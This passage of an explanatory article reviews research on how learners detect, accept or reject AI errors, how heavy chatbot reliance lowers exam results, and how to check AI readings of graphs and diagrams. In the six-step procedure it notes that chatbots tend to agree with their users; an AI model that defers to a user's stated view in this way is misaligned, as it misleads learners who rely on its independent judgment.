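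Young children can therefore catch an AI system's mistakes when they know the material. The Scratch pupils were older on average but had only had six programming lessons. This is a problem for learning with AI, because pupils are most likely to ask about what they understand least.

The Duke students also had to say whether each answer was right before they could move on, so even someone who guessed would have rejected half of the wrong answers on average. The statistics learners had to notice errors unprompted while solving problems, and someone who never thought about errors would have reported none. The figures of 15% and 92% therefore come from tasks with very different baselines. A pupil with a photographed worksheet is in much the same position as the statistics learners, since chatbots rarely ask whether she agrees with the answer.

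Expecting errors probably affected the students' judgments too. Half of the answers in the Duke survey were wrong, and its questions about detecting AI errors made the purpose fairly clear. Students who expect errors will look harder for them but also doubt more of the right answers, which fits the false rejection rate of 21%. Suspicion alone can't explain the results, because it would have led students to reject right and wrong answers equally often.

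The two studies also differed in subject and type of error, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The Duke students were volunteers from one university, and each judged only two wrong answers. Their 92% is better evidence of what knowledgeable students can do when they have to judge an answer than of what they do with their own homework.

### Students also ignore right answers

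Learners can do worse by rejecting AI answers as well as by accepting them. In autumn 2023, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (*Do Students Rely on AI?*, 2025) replaced the human peers in study sessions at Johns Hopkins University with a text version of ChatGPT-4 for 30 minutes. They analysed 315 conversations in which 182 students used it for quiz questions in subjects such as physics, chemistry and economics.

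| ChatGPT's answer | Student followed it | Student did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | 131 | 81 |
| Wrong | 30 | 26 |

The table leaves out 47 conversations in which ChatGPT's answer was correct but did not address the student's question, often because the student had not included the quiz problem. In the remaining conversations, students did not follow 81 of ChatGPT's 212 correct answers (38%). They still got the quiz question right in 35 of these cases, but got it wrong in the other 46.

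Students followed wrong answers from ChatGPT in fewer than one in ten conversations, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that they did not rely on AI too much. But the figure is low mainly because ChatGPT was usually right. The students were cautious whether it was right or wrong. They followed it 54% of the time when it was wrong and 62% of the time when it was right and relevant, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

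A student might ignore an answer without judging it wrong, because she prefers her own method or has run out of time. The researchers used another AI model to classify the conversations, and its labels agreed with human ones in just over 85% of the cases they checked, so the smaller numbers are approximate. ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time, and students who had lost their usual human helper may have been especially reluctant to use it.

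Even when students followed correct and relevant advice, they got the quiz question wrong in 66 of 131 cases. ChatGPT correctly told one student that the change in entropy equals heat divided by temperature. The student then divided by 20, the temperature in degrees Celsius, but the formula needs the temperature in kelvin, 293.

### Who decides to check?

People who have a way to check an answer may not use it, and some of those who do will ask the same chatbot. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied this with 199 adults, aged about 46 on average. They answered six factual multiple-choice questions after seeing a text chatbot's suggestion, which was wrong half the time. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button to search the web, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

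During the experiment, 87% of participants used at least one of these ways of checking. About 72% opened another source, while roughly one in seven participants checked only by sending the same chatbot another message.

Checking depended much more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. This suggests that its wrong answers didn't look particularly suspicious, so anyone who checked only suspicious answers would have missed many of the errors.

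Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources and more likely to ask the experiment's chatbot a further question. They also did worse when the chatbot was wrong, as did people who felt familiar with the topic. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on prior knowledge, since someone can feel familiar with animals that recognise themselves in mirrors without knowing which species researchers identified first.

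People who checked answers with other AI tools were more accurate overall, but visiting ordinary websites made no measurable difference. This is probably partly because Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose facts on which popular sources conflict or mislead. For instance, a 2001 study showed mirror recognition in dolphins, but many websites credit elephants, which researchers studied later. Someone who opened one page could easily find support for the chatbot's mistake. A student who looks up a standard formula in a textbook is less likely to have this problem.

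Participants also agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when its tone was friendly. Half of the experiment used a version that added emojis, enthusiasm and friendly phrases to the same answers. Few participants mentioned the tone when explaining their decisions. The Scratch pupils may have been open to a similar influence, since 17 of the 23 found their tutor's voice friendly and patient.

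The participants were adults aged 19 to 78 recruited online, not a class of learners, and the reward for accuracy was only 10 pence per question on top of their hourly pay. They had also agreed to install software that tracked their browsing, which many people refused to do. The experiment is therefore better evidence that checking habits differ than of how many pupils have each habit.

### How many errors get through?

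The number of errors that learners accept depends on how often the system is wrong and how many of its errors they detect. The table assumes that learners receive 1,000 answers, and combines the detection rates from the statistics and Duke studies with two error rates. The first is 26%, the share of picture problems that the three systems tested by Syal and colleagues got wrong, and the second is 5%, to represent a better system.

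| Wrong answers out of 1,000 | Errors that pass at 15% detection | Errors that pass at 92% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 260 | 221 | 21 |
| 50 | about 43 | 4 |

This is an illustration, because the rates come from studies of different systems, learners and subjects. But it shows that a more accurate system can't fully make up for poor checking. Learners who detect 15% of errors would accept about 43 wrong answers from the better system, twice as many as the 21 that careful learners would accept from the worse one.

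Careful learners also reject right answers. If they did so as often as the Duke students, they would reject about 156 of the less accurate system's 740 right answers and about 200 of the more accurate system's 950. They would also correctly reject 46 of the more accurate system's wrong answers, so about four in five of their rejections of its answers would be mistakes. A student's doubt about an answer from a very accurate system is therefore a reason to check further, but it doesn't prove the answer wrong.

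### Do people check less when errors are rare?

The calculation assumes that learners detect the same share of errors however many there are. This is doubtful. In experiments where people search for targets, such as weapons in X-rays of luggage, they miss a larger share when few pictures contain one. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. A pupil who has seen fifty correct explanations in a row may likewise stop looking for mistakes.

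A more accurate system could leave learners with more false beliefs if they detected a much smaller share of its errors. In the illustration, learners who detect 92% of the less accurate system's errors accept 21 wrong answers. They would accept more than 21 from the better system if they detected less than 58% of its errors.

The evidence from learners is only suggestive. In *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024), people studied video lectures with an AI assistant that answered their questions in text. Two machine learning experts found that 97.6% of its answers were factually correct. Users never pointed out an error in their messages to the assistant. They may have been less watchful because errors were rare, but they may also have been unable to recognise a mistake because the lecture material was mostly new to them.

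In the study by Yi and colleagues, the chatbot was almost always right about the Python problems, and 52% of the Python students mainly copied its answers. It made more errors in game theory, where 30% of students mainly copied. This is consistent with people becoming less careful when a system is reliable, but the comparison is rough. The two courses had different students and different kinds of problems, and the share of students who mainly checked the answers was slightly higher in Python.

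In the same study, students who had used the chatbot worried less about inaccurate AI answers afterwards, and their worry fell more clearly than that of students without access. For Python, this was a reasonable response to what they had seen. But it could leave them too trusting when they move on to something the system does badly, such as reading a circuit diagram.

Learners may not notice errors even when they are frequent. The Scratch tutor made a central factual error in about one in six replies, yet most of the children did not report noticing any mistakes. Seeing more errors can make learners more careful only if they recognise some of them as errors.

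## What do accepted errors and heavy reliance do to learning?

Accepting an AI answer can harm learning in two ways. If the answer is wrong, the learner may believe something false. If the AI did work that she needed to do herself, she may learn very little even when the answer is right. A more accurate system should reduce the first harm but not necessarily the second, for which the evidence is stronger.

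None of the studies in this section measured the effect of sending photographs. The main experiments used text, and the two large studies of ordinary schoolwork have no record of how students entered their questions into an AI system. The harm from heavy reliance probably applies to photographed homework too, since a camera makes it easier to give the work to an AI system.

### Learning from wrong feedback

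Learners can make progress even when all the feedback they receive is wrong. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, all of which worked through 12 problems on an online mathematics platform. Three groups received language-model feedback that contained errors in none, half or all of the cases, and the fourth received no feedback.

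| Feedback | Clear improvement between tests? | Clearly more improvement than with no feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Yes | Yes |
| Half wrong | No | No |
| All wrong | Yes | Yes |
| None | No | – |

The group with only wrong feedback also spent more time on the problems and felt more confused than the group with none. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners thought harder because they noticed the errors. In support of this, learners who received more errors rated the feedback as less accurate, and those who already knew more mathematics were better at recognising wrong feedback. Older research on worked examples with deliberate mistakes is consistent with this explanation. Nagashima et al. (2026) note that students who engage with wrong solutions and correct them can understand an idea more deeply than students who only study correct ones.

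This doesn't make wrong feedback harmless. The group whose feedback was half wrong showed no clear benefit, and ordinary chatbots also mix right and wrong answers. Those learners may have had less reason to question the wrong feedback because the rest was reliable. But with only about 63 people per group, chance may partly explain why they did worse than the group whose feedback was all wrong. The experiment used the same questions in the tests before and after, and it did not measure long-term learning.

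The results also look very different from those of the statistics study by Li and colleagues, in which learners whose chatbot made errors solved far fewer practice problems. The most likely reason is that most of Li's learners did not notice the errors. A wrong answer can prompt harder thinking only if the learner senses that something is wrong, and an AI system that misreads a graph often still gives an explanation with no contradictions. Learners who accept such an explanation are probably more like those in the statistics study.

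Feedback that approves a wrong answer may be especially harmful. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which examines AI feedback in statistics teaching, cites earlier research in which students had more trouble detecting this kind of error than others.

### A trial in a Turkish high school

In the best-known experiment on heavy reliance, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

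Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. A teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised and took a closed-book exam without any help. Every exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems. During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes, another had a plain chatbot similar to ChatGPT, and a third had a chatbot that gave hints. The researchers instructed the hint-giving chatbot not to reveal the full solution, and teachers supplied it with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. Students typed their messages to both chatbots.

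The table shows average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as students' previous grades.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the hint-giving chatbot scored 127% higher than the textbook group in practice but almost the same in the exam, so their extra success in practice did not lead to more learning.

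The school had placed students in these classes at random, and the researchers then chose which kind of help each class got, so the results are good evidence that access to the plain chatbot caused the lower exam scores. They are weaker evidence about lasting knowledge, because students took each exam straight after practising.

### Were the chatbot's errors to blame?

The plain chatbot often made mistakes, so it could have lowered exam scores by teaching students wrong methods. To investigate this, Bastani and colleagues asked the chatbot for the answer to each of 57 practice problems ten times, and reported the results in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The chatbot was right 51% of the time, used faulty steps 42% of the time and made arithmetic errors 8% of the time.

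When the chatbot often used faulty steps on a practice problem, students did worse on that problem but not measurably worse on the matching exam question. If they had studied the faulty method and believed it, they would probably have used it again in the exam. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as faulty methods did, although high school students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?" This suggests that many of them copied the solution without reading it closely, and so learned neither the chatbot's faulty methods nor its correct ones.

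The evidence is not conclusive about how much of the exam loss came from the chatbot's errors. The researchers' estimates imply that about two-thirds of the loss would have remained on problems that the chatbot always solved correctly, but they are too imprecise to rule out zero loss on those problems. Comparing the two chatbots doesn't settle the question, because the hint-giving version differed both in having the correct solutions and in withholding them.

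*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used the more capable ChatGPT-4. This may be because the tasks rarely needed the newer model's abilities. Questions with pictures often do need those abilities, so the result may not apply to them.

### Two and a half years of homework in China

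In a much larger study, pupils' homework marks rose after they started using AI, so most of the answers they handed in must have been good enough, but their exam marks fell. The study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), used 30 months of data on 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. The pupils chose their own AI tools, most often Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and by June 2025 around 80% of them used AI.

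| Outcome | Change after starting to use AI | Time since first use |
|---|---|---|
| Homework marks | +18% | 6–10 months |
| Time per homework assignment | 64 to 45 minutes | 6–10 months |
| Monthly closed-book exams | −20% | 6–10 months |
| High school entrance exam | −24% | 2 years or more |
| College entrance exam | −18% | 2 years or more |

The percentages for marks are relative to the average for pupils not using AI, so a 20% fall would take an average pupil from 100 to 80. Entrance exams cover several years of material, some of which pupils had learned before they started using AI. This probably explains why the full effect took longer to appear. A short experiment could therefore miss much of the damage.

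The losses seem to come mainly from pupils who had AI do their homework. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, faster than almost any pupil who didn't use AI. They got high homework marks and very low exam marks. The other 19% spent about as long on homework as pupils without AI, got higher homework marks and did about as well in exams. Their marks were close to average before they started using AI, so they were not simply the strongest pupils.

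Making everyone spend longer on homework might not fix the problem, because pupils who kept working may have had stricter parents or known better how to study with a chatbot. The homework alone also can't easily explain the whole loss, since the time saved was only 5% to 6% of pupils' weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the same pupils also used AI for other schoolwork, and that without practice they learned less from later lessons.

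High-achieving pupils lost more than low-achieving ones, with falls of 24% in the top third and 16% in the bottom third. This may be because high achievers had been getting more out of their homework before they stopped doing it, although weaker pupils are more exposed to mistaken approval of their work.

**How strong is the evidence about cause?** Strömberg and colleagues compared how pupils' marks changed after they first used AI with how the marks of pupils who never used it changed over the same period. Pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI, but before the users started, the two groups had almost identical marks, which had moved in parallel. This makes it unlikely that the users were already falling behind. Losses were also larger with heavier use, rising from 5% for pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week to 30% for those who used it for five hours or more.

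The main alternative explanation is that some pupils lost interest in school and turned to AI at the same time. This may have happened to some, but it would have to have happened to a great many to produce an average fall of 20%. Only five pupils who weren't using AI had a fall that large over six months. The evidence is weaker on when pupils started using AI, because they reported the dates afterwards, although teachers had told them to check the registration dates in their apps.

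The losses are also extremely large for a study of this kind, at 1.4 standard deviations in average exam marks, or about half that when measured subject by subject. The results come from one county and need confirmation elsewhere, and the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the effect.

The loss five months after pupils started using AI fell from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025, possibly because pupils or teachers were adapting. The tools improved greatly over the same period, but a substantial loss remained.

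Pupils most often used AI for mathematics, but the researchers did not separate typed questions from photographed ones.

### Word problems and graphs on ALEKS

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found signs of a similar loss in the United States, using data from the mathematics platform ALEKS. The time high school students spent on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems. The fall was 27% for college students and 9% for middle school pupils, with no detectable change in Grade 5. Older students generally do more of their work unsupervised.

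The researchers then looked at 12.2 million response times from college mathematics placement tests. After ChatGPT's release, the time unsupervised students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to the time they spent on graph problems. Supervised students showed no such change, so students are unlikely to have simply become quicker at word problems.

To see whether knowledge had changed too, the researchers analysed 6,698 answers from supervised tests that students took after a period of practice. They used only questions chosen at random, because the platform normally adjusts questions to the student. Over the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would take a student from 80% right (odds of 4 to 1) to 75% right (3 to 1).

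The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes the result as a drop from about 80% right to about 60%, but a drop that large would cut the odds of a right answer by more than 60%. Those percentages may come from the researchers' chart of yearly averages, which are not adjusted in the same way as the estimate.

In unsupervised tests, the odds of a right answer to a word problem rose by 85%. A change in teaching or in the kind of student taking the test could explain either this rise or the fall in supervised tests, but could not easily explain both. The use of AI easily explains both, since students could get answers from a chatbot when unsupervised but had to rely on what they knew when supervised.

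Even so, the study is weaker evidence about individual learners than the Turkish trial. Rismanchian and colleagues could not see whether anyone used AI. The practice times and test results also come from different groups of students, so the researchers could not check how students who copied answers did later. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

Graph problems, which are harder to hand over to a chatbot, served as the comparison. The time students spent on them stayed stable through 2025, which suggests that few were avoiding the work by sending screenshots to a chatbot. Rismanchian and colleagues warn that better picture input and AI agents that can operate a browser will make such problems easier to hand over. If that happens, students could lose the practice they still get from graphs.

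### Why learners may not notice

In the Turkish trial, students who had used the plain chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Students who had used the hint-giving chatbot thought they had done significantly better, but their results were about the same as the textbook group's. Even high-achieving students were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a University of Pennsylvania business school publication.

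Students who practise with a chatbot have good reasons to feel that they are learning, because they get more problems right and follow explanations that seem clear. Working without help feels worse, and students can mistake that for a sign that they are learning less. Strömberg and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students made this mistake when more demanding lessons required more effort.

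Homework marks can mislead teachers and parents too. Among the Chinese pupils who used AI and had above-average homework marks, those with higher homework marks tended to have lower exam marks. The exam losses built up over about six months, and a teacher who saw only one subject could easily have mistaken them for an ordinary bad spell. A pupil who relies heavily on AI may therefore get no clear warning until a closed-book exam.

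### When AI tutoring helps

AI can also improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people, mostly adults, worked on mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. The difference in gains between those with ChatGPT's help and those with the tutors' help was small enough to be due to chance.

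The timing of help may matter. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested an AI tutor for mathematics practice in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026). Students with the tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more accurately. The clearest benefit came after a mistake, when they were more likely to get the next attempt right. On a test a week later, the most encouraging results came from students who had the tutor and also had to get three answers in a row right, but their gains were only marginally significant and mainly on material they had practised.

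Students with this tutor spent more time on each question where they got help, but the students in China and on ALEKS spent less. A pupil who photographs a problem before trying it skips the stage where the tutor seemed to help most.

University students may also benefit. Strömberg and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by Kestin and colleagues in which first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time with a carefully designed AI tutor than in an interactive class. These students were highly motivated, however. The Chinese pupils could also have chosen tutoring tools, many of them free or cheap, but most used general chatbots that gave quick answers. A successful trial shows that a tutor can work when students use it, but it does not show that they will choose it for their homework.

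The wider evidence is growing but still limited. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford SCALE review published in November, identified 52 studies of primary and secondary education that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in the March review. Those 52 were about 3% of the 1,686 papers in the collection it drew on. Five of the new studies of AI for students took place in American schools, compared with none in the March review. The March review found mixed results when students used AI and more promising results when educators did.

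More optimistic summaries should be read with some care. 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* covers the withdrawal of a 2025 meta-analysis that had reported a positive effect on students' learning. Combining dozens of studies does not make up for poor ones. Many experiments also measure the work students produce with AI, which can badly overstate what they have learned, as the practice scores in Turkey show.

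It is also unclear how well the gains would carry over to questions with pictures. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of AI in mathematics learning, notes that word problems may suit language models better than geometry, which requires handling visual information. A tutor that gives good hints about typed algebra could give poor ones about a triangle whose angles it has misread.

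## Which checks catch a misread picture?

To catch a reading error, a learner has to go back to the picture or to reliable data behind it. Checking the formulas and arithmetic isn't enough, as the velocity-time graph showed. The safest approach is to get a written description of the picture before asking for a solution, so the learner can check the description against the picture.

### A procedure in six steps

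The examples use the same graph, whose line starts at 2 m/s but which the system read as starting at 0.

1. Write down your own reading of the picture. For the graph, this means the quantity and unit on each axis and the values at both ends of the line (2 m/s at 0 seconds and 8 m/s at 4 seconds).
2. Upload the picture and ask the system only to describe it. Ask for the same items, but don't include your own reading.
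3. Compare the two readings item by item, and look at the picture again wherever they differ.
4. Correct the description, mentioning only what is visible, such as "the line starts at 2 m/s, not 0".
5. Ask for the solution, and make sure that it uses the corrected value.
6. Test the result without the system, for example by estimating the area under the line.

A pupil who reads the system's description of a graph first may see what it led her to expect, so she should write her own description before asking. She should also leave hers out of the request, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. If the two descriptions differ, hers could be the wrong one.

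Step 5 includes a check because a system can accept a correction and then return to its earlier answer. *Querying Multimodal Scientific Papers with AI* (Chheda-Kothary, Chang and colleagues, 2026) includes an interview with a legally blind PhD student who had asked an AI tool where a graph peaked. The tool answered about 10 degrees, changed this to 15 when she questioned it, and then went back to 10.

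Six steps are a lot for one homework question, so it makes sense to save them for questions that can't be solved without the figure. Gogovi (2026), in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, recommends matching the amount of checking to the way a tool usually fails. His students check every reference that a chatbot produces from memory, but only about a quarter of the facts that a research tool extracts from papers. By the same principle, checks on a picture problem should probably focus on how the AI read the picture. In the physics textbook problems that Syal and colleagues tested, none of the wrong answers to picture problems came from a calculation error alone.

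### Evidence for describing, correcting and then solving

Syal and colleagues tested the middle part of this procedure, with a researcher in the learner's place. For each of the 34 wrong answers that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had given to picture problems, they asked the model to describe the figure. A researcher corrected any mistakes in the description, then asked for the solution. The researcher could correct the direction of a force arrow or the value where a line crossed an axis, but not the physics or the formula.

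| Cause of the wrong answer | Wrong answers | Right after the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the figure only | 17 | 17 |
| Misunderstanding the problem | 9 | 4 |
| Several kinds of error | 8 | 7 |
| **Total** | **34** | **28** |

The dialogue corrected every pure reading error but only four misunderstood problems, all with ChatGPT. A model can still choose the wrong law when its description of the picture is correct, which is one reason to test the result at the end.

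The three models had originally answered 98 of 132 questions correctly (74%), and the 28 repaired answers would raise that to 126 (95%). The higher figure assumes all 98 right answers would have stayed right, but the researchers never put those through the dialogue. If the dialogue had made five of them wrong, accuracy would have been 92%. A learner doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong, so she would have to use the dialogue on right answers too.

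The study also did not compare correction with simply asking again. Some wrong answers change from one attempt to the next, so a second attempt would probably have repaired a few of the 34 without any correction. It probably would not have repaired all 17 reading errors, because systems often repeat the same misreading. With only 17 cases, though, the true repair rate for such errors after correction could plausibly be as low as 82%.

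The biggest difference from ordinary use is that the researchers could read the figures. A pupil who photographs a graph because she doesn't understand it may not notice a mistake in the description. She may also change a correct description, and the system may then solve the wrong problem. No second person checked whether the researchers' corrections gave hints about the physics, and no students took part.

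Syal and colleagues suggest that students can get better answers by asking for a description before a solution. They didn't test this without the corrections, and other results suggest that a description alone is often not enough. For instance, GPT-5.2 described the drone and the boat before each of its wrong answers. The description is useful mainly because it lets a person see the misreading.

### What the other checks catch

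Most of the checks pupils learn at school test the reasoning, so most of them miss the wrong starting value in the velocity-time graph. These checks are still worth doing because the systems make reasoning errors too.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Does it find the misread start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Wrong formulas, forgotten conversions | Wrong values with the right units | No |
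| Rough estimate from the system's numbers | Impossible results, misplaced decimal points | Plausible wrong values | No |
| Substituting the answer back | Slips in algebra and arithmetic | Wrong starting values | No |
| Working backwards | The same slips | Wrong starting values, unless the learner looks them up in the picture | Only with another look at the graph |
| Textbook explanation or reliable website | Wrong laws, formulas and definitions | Mistakes about this particular picture | No |
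| Asking the same system again | Errors that vary | Errors that it repeats | Perhaps |
| Asking a second system | Errors that the two don't share | Errors that they share | Perhaps |
| Typing in the data | The system's reading errors | The learner's own reading errors | Yes, if she reads the graph correctly |
| Comparing a description with the picture | Reading errors | Reasoning errors | Yes |

For this graph, the system gave an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a distance of 16 metres, but the correct answers were 1.5 m/s² and 20 metres. The acceleration passes a unit check in either case, because dividing metres per second by seconds gives the right unit. The distance also passes a rough check, because it is less than the 32 metres an object would cover at the top speed of 8 m/s for the full 4 seconds. Substituting the acceleration back gives a final velocity of 0 + 2 × 4 = 8 m/s, which matches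 the graph.

Working backwards is more helpful. If the object covers 16 metres in 4 seconds, its average velocity is 4 m/s. To average 4 m/s and finish at 8 m/s with steady acceleration, it must start at 0 m/s. The calculation contains no contradiction, but it gives the pupil a starting velocity to check against the graph, where the line starts at 2 m/s.

She can also find the error by estimating the distance from the graph itself, instead of from the system's numbers as in the rough estimate above. The line is at 5 m/s halfway through, so the distance should be about 5 × 4 = 20 metres.

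A textbook can confirm that distance equals average velocity multiplied by time, but the system got that formula right and misread the graph. If the book has the answer to this exact question, 20 metres, the pupil will know that something is wrong, but not where. The answer key is useful because its author read the graph correctly.

Gogovi teaches students to check what an AI tool writes about a paper against the paper itself. For a picture question, the equivalent source is the picture, with its caption and any data table. Students can use a good website about acceleration to check the formula, but not what the AI read from the picture.

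### Typing in the data

Typing in the data lets the system skip the picture. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to write programs to answer counting questions about networks of up to 100 numbered circles joined by lines. It got 66 of 240 answers right when it worked from the picture in one go, and 216 of 240 when it had an exact list of the connections.

That list came from the program that drew the diagrams. A pupil has to make her own, and any mistake in it will carry over into the solution. But for a graph with a few important points or a circuit with four components, typing the list is quick and makes her read the picture first. It is less practical for a photograph of cells or a crowded map.

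### Asking the same system again

Asking again with the same picture adds little. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), Khanbayov and Kurban had three small models answer questions about charts. Combining eight answers to the same image changed accuracy by −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points compared with asking once. Drawing the same data in eight different styles and combining those answers raised accuracy by 5.5 to 6.1 points. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the result makes sense because a new drawing may lead the model to make a different mistake.

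Agreement between repeated answers is also a poor sign of correctness on hard text questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. In one part of the science results, 77% of the entries were highly consistent, but 48% of those were wrong.

A pupil can rotate a chart, though she usually lacks the data to redraw it in another style. *Seeing vs. Counting* tested rotation on 96 network diagrams. The model listed the connections in each diagram twice and, wherever the lists differed, looked at a close-up of the two circles in question. The final list was exactly right for 57 diagrams when both readings used the upright picture, and for 86 when the second reading used a rotated copy.

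The two readings of the upright picture missed 113 of the same connections. A reading of the upright picture and a reading of the picture turned by 90 degrees had only 7 misses in common. Turning the picture upside down also worked, with 23 shared misses and 86 exact lists.

The close-ups were most useful for checking a specific detail that was in doubt. In an earlier run, the model used them to judge all 207 disputed connections correctly. Cutting the picture into pieces and reading each one gave worse results than reading it whole, so a pupil should photograph the whole diagram first and then zoom in on the detail she doubts.

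The experiment used clean computer-drawn diagrams and no photographs. Rotating an image also adds no information, so it can't reveal a wire hidden behind another wire, though a photograph taken from a different position might.

### Do different systems make the same mistakes?

A second system does catch some errors, but fewer than it would if the two made mistakes independently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this with 15 downloadable models that judged whether written statements were true. The chance that both models in a pair are wrong depends on their error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and on the correlation between their errors, *ρ*:

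P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two systems each get 20% of true-or-false questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. The average correlation for the models' written answers was 0.25. That much correlation would add 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4 percentage points, so both systems would be wrong on 8% of questions.

| Out of 100 true-or-false questions | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.25 |
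|---|---|---|
| Both systems right | 64 | 68 |
| Systems disagree | 32 | 24 |
| Both systems wrong | 4 | 8 |
| **Share of agreed answers that are wrong** | **6%** | **11%** |

With the correlation, the second system exposes 12 of the first one's 20 errors and misses 8. An answer on which both agree still has only an 11% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for an answer from one system. But some real pairs did much worse than this example, with up to 37% of the statements that both models accepted being false.

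Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in choosing systems from different companies. Each model's accuracy mattered more than who had made it. They compared pairs of models within and across families, using simple classifiers that judged each statement from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, both models accepted 8.9% of false statements when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another type, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

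Even on questions with more than two options, systems often give the same wrong answer, so comparing them may not alert the learner to the error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

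Unanimous errors are rarer on some kinds of schoolwork. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on an answer that didn't match the answer key for 6 of 198 hard science questions and none of 530 mathematics questions. At least four of the six were genuine shared errors. In one, all the models gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. Comparing the units of an answer with those in the question can catch this kind of mistake even when every system agrees.

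The format of the question matters too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on science questions. When the questions were multiple-choice, at least one model almost always had the right answer. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, all 67 sometimes got the same question wrong. Pupils usually ask for a written answer, so every system they try could be wrong. Better models won't necessarily solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to agree if they were more accurate models.

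**Shared errors with pictures.** Those results all come from text, and there is less evidence on pictures. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that a question asked about and measured how much the model's answer changed. For 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and the test, the answer hardly changed. The six models tended to be insensitive to the same pictures, even across model families (the average correlation was 0.37 between models from different families and 0.51 between models from the same family).

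Zhang also shows six pictures that three models all got wrong while assigning their answers a probability above 99%. These are selected examples from small downloadable models, so they don't show how often this happens. But larger commercial systems can share misreadings too, as they did with the word "cirto" and the pink cube.

The systems disagree much more on other pictures. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), four commercial systems read the direction of symbols on eye charts and agreed with one another only modestly. In their fast modes, ChatGPT was correct 97% of the time and Gemini 43%. The majority answer was a good guide to accuracy overall, but it was less trustworthy on a chart where every symbol pointed right, because the models shared a tendency to answer "right" and could be correct by luck.

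A second system is therefore most useful when it disagrees with the first, because the pupil then knows which part of the picture to look at again. Agreement makes a misreading less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the graph example, a second system could easily assume a start at zero as well. Asking both systems for descriptions rather than solutions helps, because any disagreement is then about something the pupil can see.

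### Other kinds of picture

With a **biology image**, the pupil should check the visible features separately from their names. She can ask the AI for the number, shape and colour of the structures, the scale bar, and the point where each label line ends, then compare the answers with the image. Names are harder to check because a beginner may not know what each type of cell looks like. She can ask which visible features support a name, then compare those features with a labelled image in her textbook.

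A pupil can't check a description of a **historical photograph** by substituting an answer back, as they could with an equation. The description should list people, clothing, objects and any writing, but leave out the date, place and event. Those are usually inferences, and the pupil needs a caption or an archive's record to check them. For example, a plausible description of a 1930s street may match the clothes but name the wrong city.

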